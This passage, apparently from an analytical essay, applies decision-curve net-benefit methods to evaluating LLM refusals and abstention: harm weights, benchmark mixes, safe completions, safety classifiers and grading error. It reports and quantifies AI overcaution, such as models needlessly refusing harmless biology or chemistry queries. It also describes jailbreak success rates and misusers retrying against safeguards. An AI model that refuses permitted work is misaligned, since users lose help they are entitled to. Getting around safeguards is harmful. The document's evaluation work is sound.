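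The conflict is sharper with language models, because the organization that sets the penalty often bears little of the harm. Zellinger and Thomson's $333 is the cost of a diagnostic error to whoever might be sued. On their figures, 1,499 of every 1,500 errors lead to no lawsuit, so those errors add nothing to the $333, even if they hurt patients. A chatbot company that mainly wants to keep its users may instead overestimate the harm of abstentions, because it may count every lost user as harm, including those who were better off looking elsewhere.

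Users can also set the penalty too low when other people bear the harm. Suppose that a wrong answer about an elevator's capacity harms an engineer as much as a correct one helps, and harms the passengers 98 times as much. The engineer's own penalty is 1, so the engineer would accept any answer more likely right than wrong. Counting the harm to passengers raises the penalty to 99 and the confidence threshold from 50% to 99%. Letting users switch a filter off is therefore reasonable for a quiz app, where users bear nearly all the consequences, but not for elevator safety.

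An evaluator who doubts that a benefit to the engineer can make up for a harm to the passengers can calculate the net benefit for each group separately. An intervention that helps every group is then easy to defend, and the separate results also show when an intervention helps users but harms bystanders.

### Fixing the weights in advance

Severity weights give an evaluator more ways to get a preferred result. An evaluator could favor filter B by using a single penalty, or favor filter A by reclassifying a few of its minor errors as grave. Choosing the weights before the test makes this harder. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating a study's objectives and the outcomes it will measure in a protocol, ideally before the study begins. For a weighted score, the protocol should also include the penalties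 and the definition of each severity class. Graders should then classify the errors without knowing which version of the model made them.

A protocol can specify a range instead of a single number, as with the biopsy thresholds. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* presents a model that could help decide which samples need expert review. The researchers decided in advance to draw conclusions only from thresholds between 0.05 and 0.30, but they plotted the curve up to 0.95 so that readers who prefer a different threshold can see the result there.

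Evaluators don't always follow their own protocols. Gringras registered a plan that excluded pilot data from the main analysis, but then included some. Because the plan was public and the paper discloses the change, readers can take it into account.

Fixing a weight in advance also doesn't make it a good one. An evaluator could take the penalty of −0.69 from the satisfaction ratings, register it before the test and follow the protocol exactly, and a model would still score higher by making things up.

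## Refusing harmful and harmless requests: how the mix changes the verdict

A correct answer can also do harm. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the model should refuse, because an accurate answer would be the most harmful one. An intervention that changes refusals therefore affects two kinds of error, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many requests of each kind the model receives, which most safety tests can't show.

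### Net benefit with the mix made explicit

Vickers and colleagues give a formula for the net benefit of a medical test in which the share of patients who have the disease is a separate term. It also works for refusals, with a harmful request in place of a patient who has the disease and a refusal in place of treatment. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, and let H be the harm of one harmful reply, measured in needless refusals. (H is an average, since some harmful replies are far worse than others.) An intervention then changes net benefit per request by

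π × (fall in compliance with harmful requests) × H − (1 − π) × (rise in refusals of harmless requests).

Suppose a safeguard cuts compliance with harmful requests from 20% to 5% and raises refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 4%. Here is what it does to a million requests, depending on the mix:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful replies prevented | Harmless requests newly refused | Needless refusals per harmful reply prevented |
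|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75,000 | 15,000 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 15,000 | 27,000 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 29,700 | 19.8 |
| 0.1% | 150 | 29,970 | 199.8 |
| 0.01% | 15 | 29,997 | 1,999.8 |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the safeguard prevents five harmful replies for each harmless request it newly refuses. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, it refuses about 200 harmless requests for each harmful reply it prevents. The last column gives this ratio, which is also the break-even value of H, so the safeguard then has a net benefit only if one harmful reply outweighs about 200 needless refusals. That is easy to justify for help with nerve agents but not for crude jokes. The net reclassification index is 0.12 in every row because it subtracts the increase in the refusal rate for harmless requests from the increase for harmful ones, and neither depends on the mix.

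Refusing a single request is better than complying when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 1/(1 + H). With H = 200, this threshold is about 0.5%. Thresholds for refusing dangerous requests are therefore low, as they are for prostate biopsies.

Combining a realistic H with a benchmark's mix of harmful and harmless requests can lead to absurd conclusions. With H = 200 and half of requests harmful, the safeguarded model does harm worth about 5 needless refusals per request, while a model that refuses everything does harm worth only 0.5, so the evaluator would conclude that the company should switch the model off. With one harmful request in 1,000, the safeguarded model does less harm, at 0.05 per request compared with 1.0 for the model that refuses everything.

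### Benchmarks as case-control studies

In a case-control study, researchers recruit a group of people with a disease and a group without it. They can estimate how often a test detects the disease and how often it gives a false alarm, but not how common the disease is, because they chose the size of each group.

The safety benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench contain very different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts, and neither mix is an estimate of what users ask. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) has about 80,000 harmless prompts and 600 toxic ones. A model that refused everything would be right on 44% of the prompts in XSTest but less than 1% of those in OR-Bench.

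The remedy is to keep the two error rates separate and take π from real traffic. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are. They illustrate this with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. These figures apply their formula to their data:

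| Category | Test requests not refused | Share of real requests | Expected harmful replies per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

Yu and colleagues report about 11,500 and 1,200 for the last two rows, apparently because they swapped the two shares. The failure rates differ by a factor of at most nine, but the expected number of harmful replies differs by a factor of about 800. The method ignores needless refusals and assumes that real requests are as hard to recognize as the ones in the test.

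That assumption is a bigger problem for harmless requests, because over-refusal benchmarks deliberately collect the ones that models are likely to refuse. Suppose the rise from 1% to 4% in the example came from such a benchmark, only 2% of real harmless requests are of this kind, and the safeguard doesn't affect the rest. Refusals of harmless requests then rise by 0.06 percentage points overall, and the safeguard causes about 4 needless refusals for each harmful reply it prevents, rather than 200. An evaluator who corrects for the share of harmful requests, but not for the kinds of harmless ones, can therefore make a good safeguard look bad. The evaluator can fix this by multiplying the rise in refusals for each kind of harmless request by that kind's share of harmless traffic, then adding up the results.

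The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 trigger far more often on some kinds of requests than on others. When they detect a request about a restricted topic, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testers at Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, counted about 35% of tasks as refused, and another tester, Vals AI, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

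Companies can estimate the mix of harmful and harmless requests from their own traffic. In *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's researchers took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and had a model rate each one from 1 to 5 for signs of misuse. Across clusters of similar conversations, the average rating had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of conversations flagged by the company's safety classifiers. Clusters with high ratings and few flags suggested missed misuse, while those with low ratings and many flags suggested false alarms. The method depends on the model's ratings being right, since the researchers treated them as the truth.

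Random samples also contain few cases of rare misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of 5,000 will probably contain none. It is more efficient to check a large share of the flagged conversations and a small share of the others, then weight each group by its true size.

### Tests in use in 2026

XSTest and OR-Bench are now too easy to distinguish between leading text models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and described the classic over-refusal sets as "close to saturated".

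Over-refusal is still common in models that accept audio. On *AOR-Bench* (2026), a newer test of harmless requests that seem harmful, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Adding a written description of the background sounds lowered every model's average refusal rate. The benchmark reports refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately but also combines them into one score, which requires weighting the two kinds of error.

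A safeguard can also do well on an old benchmark and badly where a company wants to use it. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes, which try to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activations. The probes blocked few harmless requests on one benchmark, but blocked more when the harmless requests were on the same topics as harmful ones. Even after recalibration on examples like these, the main probes blocked 9 to 18 of 70 harmless requests.

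### Safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse outright. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that replaced this for GPT-5. It judges the reply instead of the request. They first trained the model on examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer to a harmless request, a general answer without operational detail on a restricted topic, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In a second stage, the model tried out replies to sensitive prompts and received

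reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A refusal that offers good alternatives also counts as helpful.

This reward implicitly sets a weight on harm, because a severe violation earns zero, the same as a safe reply that helps nobody. Suppose a full answer earns 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is a severe violation, while a cautious answer always earns 0.6. The full answer has the higher expected reward whenever it is more than 60% likely to be safe. This is equivalent to a penalty of only 1.5 in the terms used for factual errors. The reward would therefore favor a full answer with a 35% chance of a severe violation, a risk few people would accept on a question about pathogens. The problem is smaller when the policy is clear, because the model can be nearly certain which replies are safe.

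Yuan and colleagues compared two models that resembled o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. They also compared two released models, o3 (old safety training method) and GPT-5 Thinking (new method), which differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 prompts on sensitive topics from real ChatGPT traffic, with four replies per prompt. An automated grader classified each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use (unclear intent).

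In the controlled comparison, the new method made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on the others. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. Human reviewers also compared replies to 2,000 of the prompts, all on illicit behavior, without knowing which model wrote which reply:

| Comparison | Safe replies, old method | Safe replies, new method | Old method's reply more helpful | New method's reply more helpful |
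|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

When both sides improve, the new version is better whatever the mix of requests or the value of H. That possibility makes the method attractive, and these results mostly support it. But in the controlled comparison, the automated grader found slightly more unsafe replies to malicious requests about illicit behavior, so the new method could still be worse for a service that receives many such requests. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

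The helpfulness scores also need careful interpretation, because the automated grader scored helpfulness, from 1 to 4, only for safe replies. The old and new models' averages therefore cover different replies. If the new method turns a dangerous full answer into a safe partial one, that reply counts toward only the new model's average. The largest gain, more than one point, was on malicious prompts, where more help is least clearly a benefit. The gains on benign and dual-use prompts in the controlled comparison were small.

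### A classifier on real traffic

Anthropic also uses classifiers, separate systems that monitor conversations and block those in which users seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's tests. That version also raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic reported at the time that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations.

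The second version has two stages. A lightweight probe of the model's activations screens every exchange, and a more powerful classifier examines the ones that look suspicious. False alarms in the first stage therefore use computing time but don't cause refusals. This version adds about 1% to the computing load, and in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the 0.05% as the share of all traffic flagged in a "shadow deployment", a trial on real traffic that normally blocks nothing. If so, some flags were probably correct, and the rate of needless refusals would be slightly lower.

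Anthropic hasn't published the share of requests that are jailbreak attempts of this kind. If the share were one in 100,000, the first version would refuse about 470 harmless queries for each successful jailbreak it prevented. The second would refuse about 60 if it stopped the same share of attacks. It probably stops more, since testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but that count isn't a success rate, so it can't go into the formula.

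H has to be the harm of an attack multiplied by the small probability that a dangerous answer leads to one, because most people who get such an answer will never build anything. Keeping someone from building a chemical weapon seems worth even 470 needless refusals, but refusing a single dangerous request is unlikely to prevent an attack.

The average refusal rate also hides which users are refused most often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder test. A working chemist could therefore be refused on about a quarter of their questions while the company reports that its average refusal rate rose by less than half a percentage point.

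Fable 5 was worse for biologists, because Anthropic launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. The company argued that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but didn't report how many it missed. The change clearly helped users with harmless requests, but nobody outside the company can calculate its net benefit without the miss rate.

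### Both sides in recent system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the new model's safety testing, plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and shows that Astra did better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. If the improvement holds for every kind of request, the mix of harmful and harmless requests doesn't affect the choice between these models.

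The mix of harmful and harmless requests still matters for estimating how much harm Astra will do. OpenAI's older safety tests had become too easy, so it built its main one from difficult real conversations that earlier models handled badly. The company warns that error rates on this test don't represent average traffic. Multiplying them by the overall share of harmful requests would therefore exaggerate the number of harmful replies.

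Some results cover only harmful requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If one cybersecurity request in 1,000 were like those in the tests, the improvement would prevent about 0.3 harmful replies per 1,000 requests. If needless refusals also rose by one percentage point, there would be about 31 more of them for each harmful reply prevented. The result doesn't include the rate of needless refusals, and a small change in that rate could determine whether the improvement was worthwhile.

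Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Someone choosing between Mythos 5.1 and a model that refuses more of both kinds would need to know the mix of harmful and harmless requests and the value of H.

### Partial help

Safe completions and fallbacks to a weaker model both produce an outcome between complying and refusing, and scoring it as either one can distort the result. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trained with an automated judge that looked for direct refusals such as "I can't do that", so a vague reply that left out the important details could pass as an answer. The paper also has a five-level scale of refusals, where level 2 is limited help or a useful safe alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026)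 describes a growing line of research on such replies, and proposes steering a model to add explanations and alternatives to its refusals without changing which requests it refuses.

To include partial help in net benefit, an evaluator needs two more numbers. Let c be the harm of giving a harmless user partial help, as a fraction of the harm of a refusal. Let d be the harm of giving a misuser partial help, as a fraction of the harm of full compliance. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, the expected harms are:

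| Reply | Expected harm, in needless refusals |
|---|---|
| Comply | p × H |
| Partial help | p × d × H + (1 − p) × c |
| Refuse | 1 − p |

For example, if H = 200, c = 0.4 and d = 0.05, the model should comply when p is below about 0.2%, give partial help when p is between about 0.2% and 5.7%, and refuse when p is higher. Without partial help, it would have to switch from complying to refusing at 0.5%. Partial help is the best choice for some range of p whenever c + d is less than 1. A question about how car thieves work easily meets this condition, because a general overview satisfies a curious reader without helping a thief much. The condition fails when the dangerous detail is the only useful part of the answer.

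The values of c and d depend on the user as well as the topic. When Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model, a patient asking about a blood test may lose almost nothing, while a scientist designing a drug may lose most of what they wanted. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one including the fallback answers and the other counting every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures sets c = 1, which is too harsh for most users.

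### When misusers adapt

People who want harmful answers change their behavior in response to safeguards, whereas tumors don't change in response to biopsy policies. This is a serious objection to using past traffic to estimate π. Misuse may be rare in a company's records because its safeguards already discourage it. If the company removed them because misuse was rare, misuse could become common. A more capable model may also attract people who had no use for the old one.

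Misusers can also try again. If a model complies with 5% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes ten attempts has a 40% chance of success. At the example's original compliance rate of 20%, the chance is 89%. The safeguard stops about half of the people who give up after ten attempts, but only about 8% of those who give up after 50. OpenAI's tests of Astra allow for repeated attempts by counting the model as successful against a series of attacks only if it avoids unsafe help in every one.

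Harmless users adapt as well. Biologists who keep getting blocked may stop asking about biology, which lowers the measured rate of needless refusals even though they still go without help. Safeguards can also affect people they never block. Fable 5 launched with some safeguards that users couldn't see. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model's system card, notes that they triggered on only 0.03% of queries and argues that the greater harm would come from the many other users who suspected that the model was secretly giving them worse answers. Anthropic later apologized and made the safeguards visible. In a statement quoted in the review, the company warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives.

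An evaluator can allow for some of this by asking how common misuse would have to be for the safeguard to pay, instead of relying on one estimate of π. The break-even odds of a request being harmful are

π / (1 − π) = (rise in needless refusals) / (fall in harmful compliance × H).

If H is 10,000, the example's safeguard has a positive net benefit once more than about one request in 50,000 is harmful. A company that has seen one harmful request in 200,000 can consider whether misuse could plausibly become four times as common after the next release. The calculation holds only if the safeguard's error rates stay the same, so the company also needs new tests as misusers change their approach.

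Companies can also treat groups of users differently. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic offers one model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

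If one request in ten from flagged accounts were harmful, the example's safeguard would refuse 1.8 harmless requests for each harmful reply it prevented. For verified organizations, with perhaps one harmful request in 100,000, it would refuse about 20,000 harmless requests for each harmful reply prevented. Using the safeguard only on flagged accounts therefore makes sense for a wide range of values of H. But misusers then have a strong reason to pose as verified researchers, so the company needs to keep measuring misuse in the verified group after the program opens.

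## Telling better judgment from more abstention and from noise

The calculations so far have not tested whether measured gains reflect better judgment. A model's net benefit can rise even if it gets no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If its accuracy on answered questions is below the threshold, its average answer does more harm than good, so withholding answers at random raises net benefit.

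For example, a model that answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right has a net benefit of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 per question at L = 3. Deleting half of its answers at random would leave about 300 correct and 200 wrong, which raises the net benefit by 0.3, to −0.3.

### The random-abstention control

An evaluator can check for this by calculating what random abstention would have scored at the new version's coverage. Withholding answers at random removes correct and wrong ones in proportion, so accuracy on answered questions stays the same and net benefit shrinks with coverage:

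net benefit of random abstention = old net benefit × (new coverage / old coverage).

In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, the filter that abstains when two answers disagree cut GPT-5's coverage from 93% to 56%. At L = 3, net benefit rose from −0.83 to about zero. Random abstention at 56% coverage would have scored −0.83 × 0.56/0.93 = −0.50. So 0.33 of the gain came from answering less, and the other 0.50 came from choosing which answers to withhold. Here are the results for all four models at L = 3, calculated from the rounded scores:

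| Model | No filter | Random abstention at the filter's coverage | Filter | Gain from answering less | Gain from choosing well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | −0.83 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.92 | −0.49 | −0.09 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.53 | −0.43 | −0.26 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The filter raised net benefit by 0.83 for both GPT-5 and Grok 4, but random abstention would have achieved about half of Grok 4's gain.

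At L = 1, the filter looks better when compared with the random-abstention control than with the unfiltered model. All four models were right on more than half of the questions they answered, so random abstention would have lowered their scores. Gemini 3 Pro's net benefit would have fallen from 0.43 to 0.30, whereas the filter raised it to 0.52. Choosing when to abstain, rather than abstaining at random, therefore added 0.22 per question, although net benefit rose by only 0.09.

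The gain from choosing well equals

new coverage × (new accuracy on answered questions − old accuracy on answered questions) × (1 + L).

The new version scores higher than the random-abstention control whenever accuracy on answered questions rises, whatever the penalty for errors. Random abstention can bring a negative score closer to zero but never above it, so the control matters most when the new version still scores below zero.

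Comparing a model with random abstention doesn't change which version has the higher net benefit. A user who is spared a wrong answer is equally well off whether the system detected the error or withheld the answer by chance. But a developer who claims that a model's judgment about when to abstain has improved has to show that the model does better than random abstention.

### Comparing systems at the same coverage

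*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* points out that randomly withholding answers lowers the hallucination rate "without improving a single decision", so it compares systems at matched coverage. If two systems answer the same number of questions, the one with fewer wrong answers also has more correct ones, so it is better regardless of the harm weight. Choosing the coverage still requires a harm weight.

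The usual way to show this is a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among answered questions against coverage as the developer varies the confidence cutoff. Random abstention gives a flat line, because it leaves the error rate unchanged. With a good confidence score, the error rate falls as coverage falls. A model trained to abstain usually has only one coverage level, so it appears as a single point, which the developer can compare with the curve at the same coverage.

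Terven and colleagues' results include a comparison at nearly equal release rates. At a threshold of 65% on TriviaQA, the original confidence filter released 40% of answers with an error rate of 23.0%, and the trained component released 41% with an error rate of 16.2%. The trained component was clearly better at choosing answers. At a threshold of 85%, the original filter released only 2 answers to 2,000 questions, too few for a useful comparison. On NQ-Open at the same threshold, it released one answer, which was wrong. Terven and colleagues still found that it scored higher than the trained component, which answered 4.3% of the questions and got a third of those answers wrong.

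Most interventions change some answers as well as withholding others, and a transition table can separate the two effects. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* measures answering ability as wrong answers corrected minus correct answers made wrong, and distinguishing ability as the share of withheld answers that had been wrong. The invented intervention from the first section corrected 30 answers and made 10 wrong, and 71% of the answers it withheld had been wrong (120 of 170). The other intervention with the same totals corrected none, but 84% of the answers it withheld had been wrong (135 of 160). The first intervention therefore improved the answers more, while the second was better at choosing which to withhold.

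The same paper used this method to study TruthRL, which trains a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, it compared TruthRL with filters on the untrained models, set to answer the same share of questions. On average, 84% of the answers TruthRL withheld had been wrong, compared with 59% for a filter based on the probability the model gave its own words. But a filter that sampled several answers and checked whether they agreed in meaning reached 85%. TruthRL still had a lower error rate than that filter because the training had also made its answers more accurate.

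This suggests a simpler recipe of training the model only for accuracy and then adding a filter. With a filter that uses the model's internal activations, the recipe had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The developer can also still adjust the cutoff.

### Standard errors from the transition table

A measured gain may also be due to the choice of test questions. The standard error estimates how far the measured gain typically falls from the gain on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the change in score on each question, because two versions of a model tend to find the same questions hard. If d is the change on one question and n is the number of questions,

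standard error = √[(average of d² − (average of d)²) / n].

The formula's inputs can all be calculated from the transition table. At L = 1, a move between correct and wrong changes the score by 2, and any other move changes it by 1. The first invented intervention caused 40 two-point moves and 180 one-point moves, so the average of d² is (40 × 4 + 180 × 1)/1,000 = 0.340. The less noisy one caused 160 moves, all one-point, for an average of 0.160. Both have an average gain of 0.110.

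| Calculation | Gain at L = 1 | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First intervention, from its table | 0.110 | 0.018 | 0.075 to 0.145 |
| Quieter intervention, from its table | 0.110 | 0.012 | 0.086 to 0.134 |
| Either one, from totals alone | 0.110 | 0.037 | 0.037 to 0.183 |

The last row treats the two versions as if they had answered different sets of questions, which is all a reader can do with only the published totals. Using the table therefore makes the interval two to three times narrower without further testing.

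The break-even threshold is also uncertain. The estimate is 15.6% for both interventions, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 26% for the first and from 10% to 21% for the second. This uncertainty matters to a user with a threshold of 20%, which falls inside both intervals, but not to one with a threshold of 50%.

Kalai and colleagues used a paired permutation test instead. If the filter made no difference, the "before" and "after" scores on any question would be interchangeable. They swapped these scores at random 200,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a gain as large as the real one. For all four models, the probability was below 1 in 100,000 at L = 1. Such low probabilities are unsurprising with 4,326 questions, since even the smallest gain, Claude Opus 4.5's 0.07, has a standard error of only about 0.005.

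A third method is bootstrapping. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* recommends bootstrapping the difference between two models at a few key thresholds, with at least 1,000 random resamples, because confidence bands on a whole plot would be hard to read. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary when the simple formula applies, but it is useful for more complicated designs. Terven and colleagues resampled both the questions and the training runs, because retraining the same model can change the result. In one of their comparisons, making the reward depend on the stated threshold raised the score by 0.051 and 0.075 in two runs and lowered it by 0.019 in the third, so a developer who had trained only once could have seen a clear gain or a loss.

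The formula can also make a result look too certain. It assumes that questions are independent, but some tests ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars also understate uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. Counts of grave errors are often far smaller than that.

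### Running the unchanged model twice

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If it answers correctly with probability p, the chance that exactly one of two runs is correct is 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p is one half. A transition table can therefore contain many moves between outcomes even if the intervention did nothing.

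The filter experiment gives a rough estimate of how many correct answers an unchanged model loses and gains between runs. GPT-5 lost 7 correct answers per 100 questions because its two answers disagreed. At most one answer in a disagreeing pair can be right, and the baseline averages over both answers, so each such pair counts as at most half a correct answer. GPT-5 was therefore right exactly once on about 14 questions in 100, assuming the consistency check made few mistakes. On 1,000 questions, an unchanged GPT-5 would lose about 70 correct answers from one run to the next and gain about 70 others. The first invented intervention lost 60 and gained 35, so we can't tell how many of those changes it caused without a second run of the old version.

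A developer can measure this noise by running the old version twice and making a transition table from the two runs. If 12 questions go from correct to wrong with no intervention, 10 such moves after an intervention are no evidence that it made any answers wrong. Moves in opposite directions tend to cancel in the totals, so the noise affects claims about individual questions more than net benefit.

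However, repeated runs can't replace a standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates noise in the model's answers from noise in the choice of questions. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 52, and each gives the same answers on every run. Rerunning them will always show the same two-point lead, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse it. The standard error from one run of each model includes both kinds of noise.

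Across many model comparisons, Wang found that noise in the answers was usually the larger of the two. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant when the evaluator compared only their total scores. Comparing them question by question lowered this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowered it to between 2 and 4.

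Setting the model to always pick its most likely next word would also remove most of this noise, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behavior under test and can make the results depend more on which questions the evaluator happened to choose.

### When the grader is wrong

A standard error also doesn't account for grading mistakes. If the grader marks a correct answer wrong, the score for that question falls from 1 to −L. If this happens on 1% of all questions, net benefit falls by 0.01 × (1 + L), which is 0.02 at L = 1 and 0.10 at L = 9. Adding questions doesn't reduce this error, because the grader makes the same mistake at the same rate.

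Some of these grading mistakes cancel when both versions give the same answer, but mistakes about withheld answers don't, so a grader that is too strict makes abstention look better than it is. Suppose 20 of the 135 "errors" that the quieter intervention withheld were really correct. It then withheld 45 correct answers and 115 wrong ones, so its gain at L = 1 falls from 0.11 to 0.07 and its break-even penalty rises from 0.19 to 0.39.

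Automatic graders are now good at judging short factual answers. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compared an automatic grader with two people on 400 answers. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.97 and 0.93 between the grader and each person, and 0.95 between the two people. With about equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, a kappa of 0.95 means that two graders disagree on about 2.5% of answers. If these disagreements were all mistakes in one direction, they would still change net benefit by 0.25 at L = 9.

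In some tests, nearly all the grading mistakes go in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an automatic grader with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The grader and the raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers. In 10.8% of cases, the grader marked an answer wrong that the raters considered correct, and in only 0.9% it made the opposite mistake. It often rejected answers that were accurate but not specific enough. By the human grades, 72.0% of the answers were correct, and GPT-4o beat always abstaining at any penalty below about 2.6. By the automatic grades, 62.1% were correct, and the penalty had to be below about 1.6. At L = 2, GPT-4o would seem worth using by the human grades but not by the automatic ones.

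A person reviewed 150 of the responses in Terven and colleagues' study with help from ChatGPT. All 64 that the automatic grader had marked correct were correct, but so were 40 that it had marked wrong. Correcting these grades barely changed the trained component's lead over the original filter on TriviaQA, from 0.0183 to 0.0180. On NQ-Open, the component's own score rose from −0.012 to −0.004. Grading mistakes can therefore matter little when comparing two filters but a lot when judging whether either beats always abstaining. They don't always cancel out in comparisons, however, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) warns that they can lead a developer to choose the wrong confidence method.

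Refusals are harder to grade because models phrase them in many ways. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested three methods of detecting them on 200 responses from 32 models. Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones, and was right on 77.5% of responses. A model trained to recognize refusals was right on 90%, and GPT-4o on 94%. An intervention that made refusals more tactful could therefore seem to make them rarer if they were counted by phrase search. The gap was smaller in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where a trained classifier matched the human labels on 96.3% of responses and phrase matching on 90.0%. But those figures exclude responses on which the human raters disagreed.

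Replies that help only partly are the hardest to grade. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), agreement was 97% for refusals, 79% for full compliance and only 49% for partial refusals. The automatic labels matched each human rater's about 92% of the time overall, mainly because 86% of the responses were plain refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of automatic judges matched the majority of three human raters on 45 of 50 responses. The panel called the other five refusals and most raters didn't, but the raters were split on all five. An intervention that replaces refusals with partial answers produces many more of these hard cases, so a grader that was accurate before may be less accurate on the new replies.

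Judging whether a reply to a harmful request is itself harmful is even less reliable. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) found that three other judges agreed with its main judge on 94% to 95% of refusal labels for harmless requests, but on only 85% to 91% of compliance labels for harmful ones. Changing the judge didn't alter the paper's conclusions, but the measured rate of harmful compliance ranged from 1.96% to 2.82%, so a prediction of harmful replies based on that rate could be 44% higher with one judge than with another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified examples and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average when attackers were trying to get around a model's safeguards.

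### Whether uncertainty should change the decision

Even with perfect grades, a gain can be too small to distinguish from chance. Medical statisticians disagree about what to do then. Some publish methods for calculating confidence intervals and running significance tests on net benefit. Others argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected utility, however uncertain it is, and use the uncertainty only to decide whether to gather more data. A doctor must decide whether to biopsy a patient and can't wait for a larger study. Requiring statistical significance favors the policy already in place, even when the evidence suggests it is worse.

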